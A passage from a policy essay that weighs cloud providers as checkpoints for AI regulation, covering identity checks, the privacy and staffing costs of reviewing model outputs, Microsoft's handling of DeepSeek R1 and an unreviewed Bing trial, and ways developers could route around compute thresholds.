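Heim and colleagues' fuller plan, in which cloud companies would also verify and enforce, has made the least progress. They suggest that a cloud company could require a developer to show government approval before putting a model on the market, but the United States has no general approval for cloud companies to check. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would create one, and cloud companies could then enforce the requirement with little technical difficulty.

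### Privacy and the cost of looking

Identity checks on large buyers raise fewer privacy problems than "monitoring" suggests. Egan and Heim's plan uses company records and chip-hours that cloud companies already have, and doesn't require anyone to read code or conversations. The few customers it covers are mostly large firms that already give similar information to their banks.

Reading prompts and outputs is much more intrusive, because they can contain medical questions, legal advice or a company's unpublished code. Ansari compares government-ordered monitoring of individual requests to surveillance of communications. A law could reduce the intrusion by letting the host check requests automatically and report only suspected violations. But checks on single requests miss attacks spread over several weeks, so it seems reasonable to ask any company that hosts a model with hacking abilities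 like Mythos's to keep data for 30 days, as Anthropic does.

Foreign customers may also worry about the American government seeing their data. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 it used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to hand over data from at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that cloud companies could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government. This would probably ease some fears, but it would depend on agreements that don't yet exist.

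The cost of reviewing outputs rises quickly with use. The chatbot in the earlier example handles 12 billion messages a week. If an automatic filter flagged one message in 10,000 for a person to read, and each reviewer could read 1,000 a week, the company would need 1,200 reviewers. If the filter flagged one in 100,000, the company would need only 120, but the filter would probably miss more misuse. Automated investigators like OpenAI's can do much of the reading, but they need extra computing power. That expense may be justified for an agent that can break into networks, but is hard to justify for one that drafts emails.

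Identity checks also cost money. Financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would involve far fewer customers and some of the world's richest companies. Their reply doesn't apply to the 2024 rule, which would have covered every foreign customer.

### Two decisions at Microsoft

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Nine days later, Microsoft offered the model on Azure. Microsoft said that R1 had undergone red teaming (adversarial testing), security reviews and automated assessments of its behaviour. Azure filtered the model's content by default, but customers could opt out.

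The episode suggests that a host can check another developer's model without the developer's help, at least when the weights are public, and much faster than the 30 days that most proposals give the government. But Microsoft's announcement didn't include the test results, so customers couldn't tell how thorough the nine days of testing had been. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that May that the company had also changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but he didn't say what those side effects were.

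If Microsoft had refused to host R1, the effect would have been limited, because Amazon offered the model the next day and anyone could already download it. A host's review protects its own customers, who may reasonably assume that a model in Microsoft's catalogue is safer than a file from the internet.

The other case involves Microsoft and OpenAI, which had set up a joint safety board to review new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was secret until OpenAI announced it in March 2023.

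Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand. Kokotajlo said that after the board learned of the tests, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

The trial is a bad precedent for relying on a cloud company as a checkpoint, though Microsoft kept it small and it apparently did no serious damage. Microsoft had the model, the servers and the users, so the board's approval mattered only if Microsoft chose to wait for it. The public learned of the missed review about a year and a half later, from someone who had left OpenAI.

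### Policing a business partner

Microsoft also had a financial reason to hurry, since it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was trying to take search users from Google. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of it. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A cloud company that stops a release by a developer it has invested in loses rental income and lowers the value of its stake.

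A cloud company may have an incentive to hold back a rival. Google, for example, could cite safety reasons to delay a competitor that rents its machines, and the competitor might struggle to show that the reasons were false. A law that lets cloud companies refuse service therefore needs clear grounds for refusal and a quick appeal.

Heim and colleagues recognise the conflict of interest and recommend extra outside scrutiny where a cloud company and a developer have close ties. They suggest licences for cloud companies, spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. These measures would help, but they depend on a capable regulator, and using cloud companies was partly meant to reduce the need for one. A regulator that can inspect Google's records of its training runs could also inspect the tests of Gemini directly.

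Cloud companies are more useful for simple duties that leave them little discretion, such as checking a customer's identity or confirming that the customer has a valid licence. These checks don't require the company to judge whether a partner's model is safe, and a regulator can easily find out afterwards whether the company did them.

### Moving elsewhere

A developer that dislikes one cloud company's checks can go to another. If only American companies had to run them, the developer could rent from Alibaba or Tencent, and the United States would lose both the business and its view of what the developer was doing. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues propose an international agreement that reserves access to advanced chips for countries that join. The chip supply gives the United States and its allies some leverage, but threatening to cut off access could also drive customers to Chinese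 chips.

A developer could instead divide its work among several cloud companies so that none sees a job above the threshold. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for the largest models. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and the developer needs 10^27, it would have to find at least ten companies with enough spare chips, and training across their data centres would be slower. The companies could also compare records, though American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

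This argument is weaker than it was in 2024. Ansari points out that developers can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. They can then stay below a training threshold and do more of the computing when people use the model. He also cites newer training methods that need much less communication between sites, so each site's activity looks more like ordinary computing.

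Developers with enough money can avoid cloud providers by building their own data centres, as Meta has. The law can still treat these developers as computing providers and make them keep the same records, but an inspector would have to check those records because no outside company would hold a copy. People who run open-weight models on private machines leave no cloud records. For those cases, Ansari would fall back on controls on the chips.
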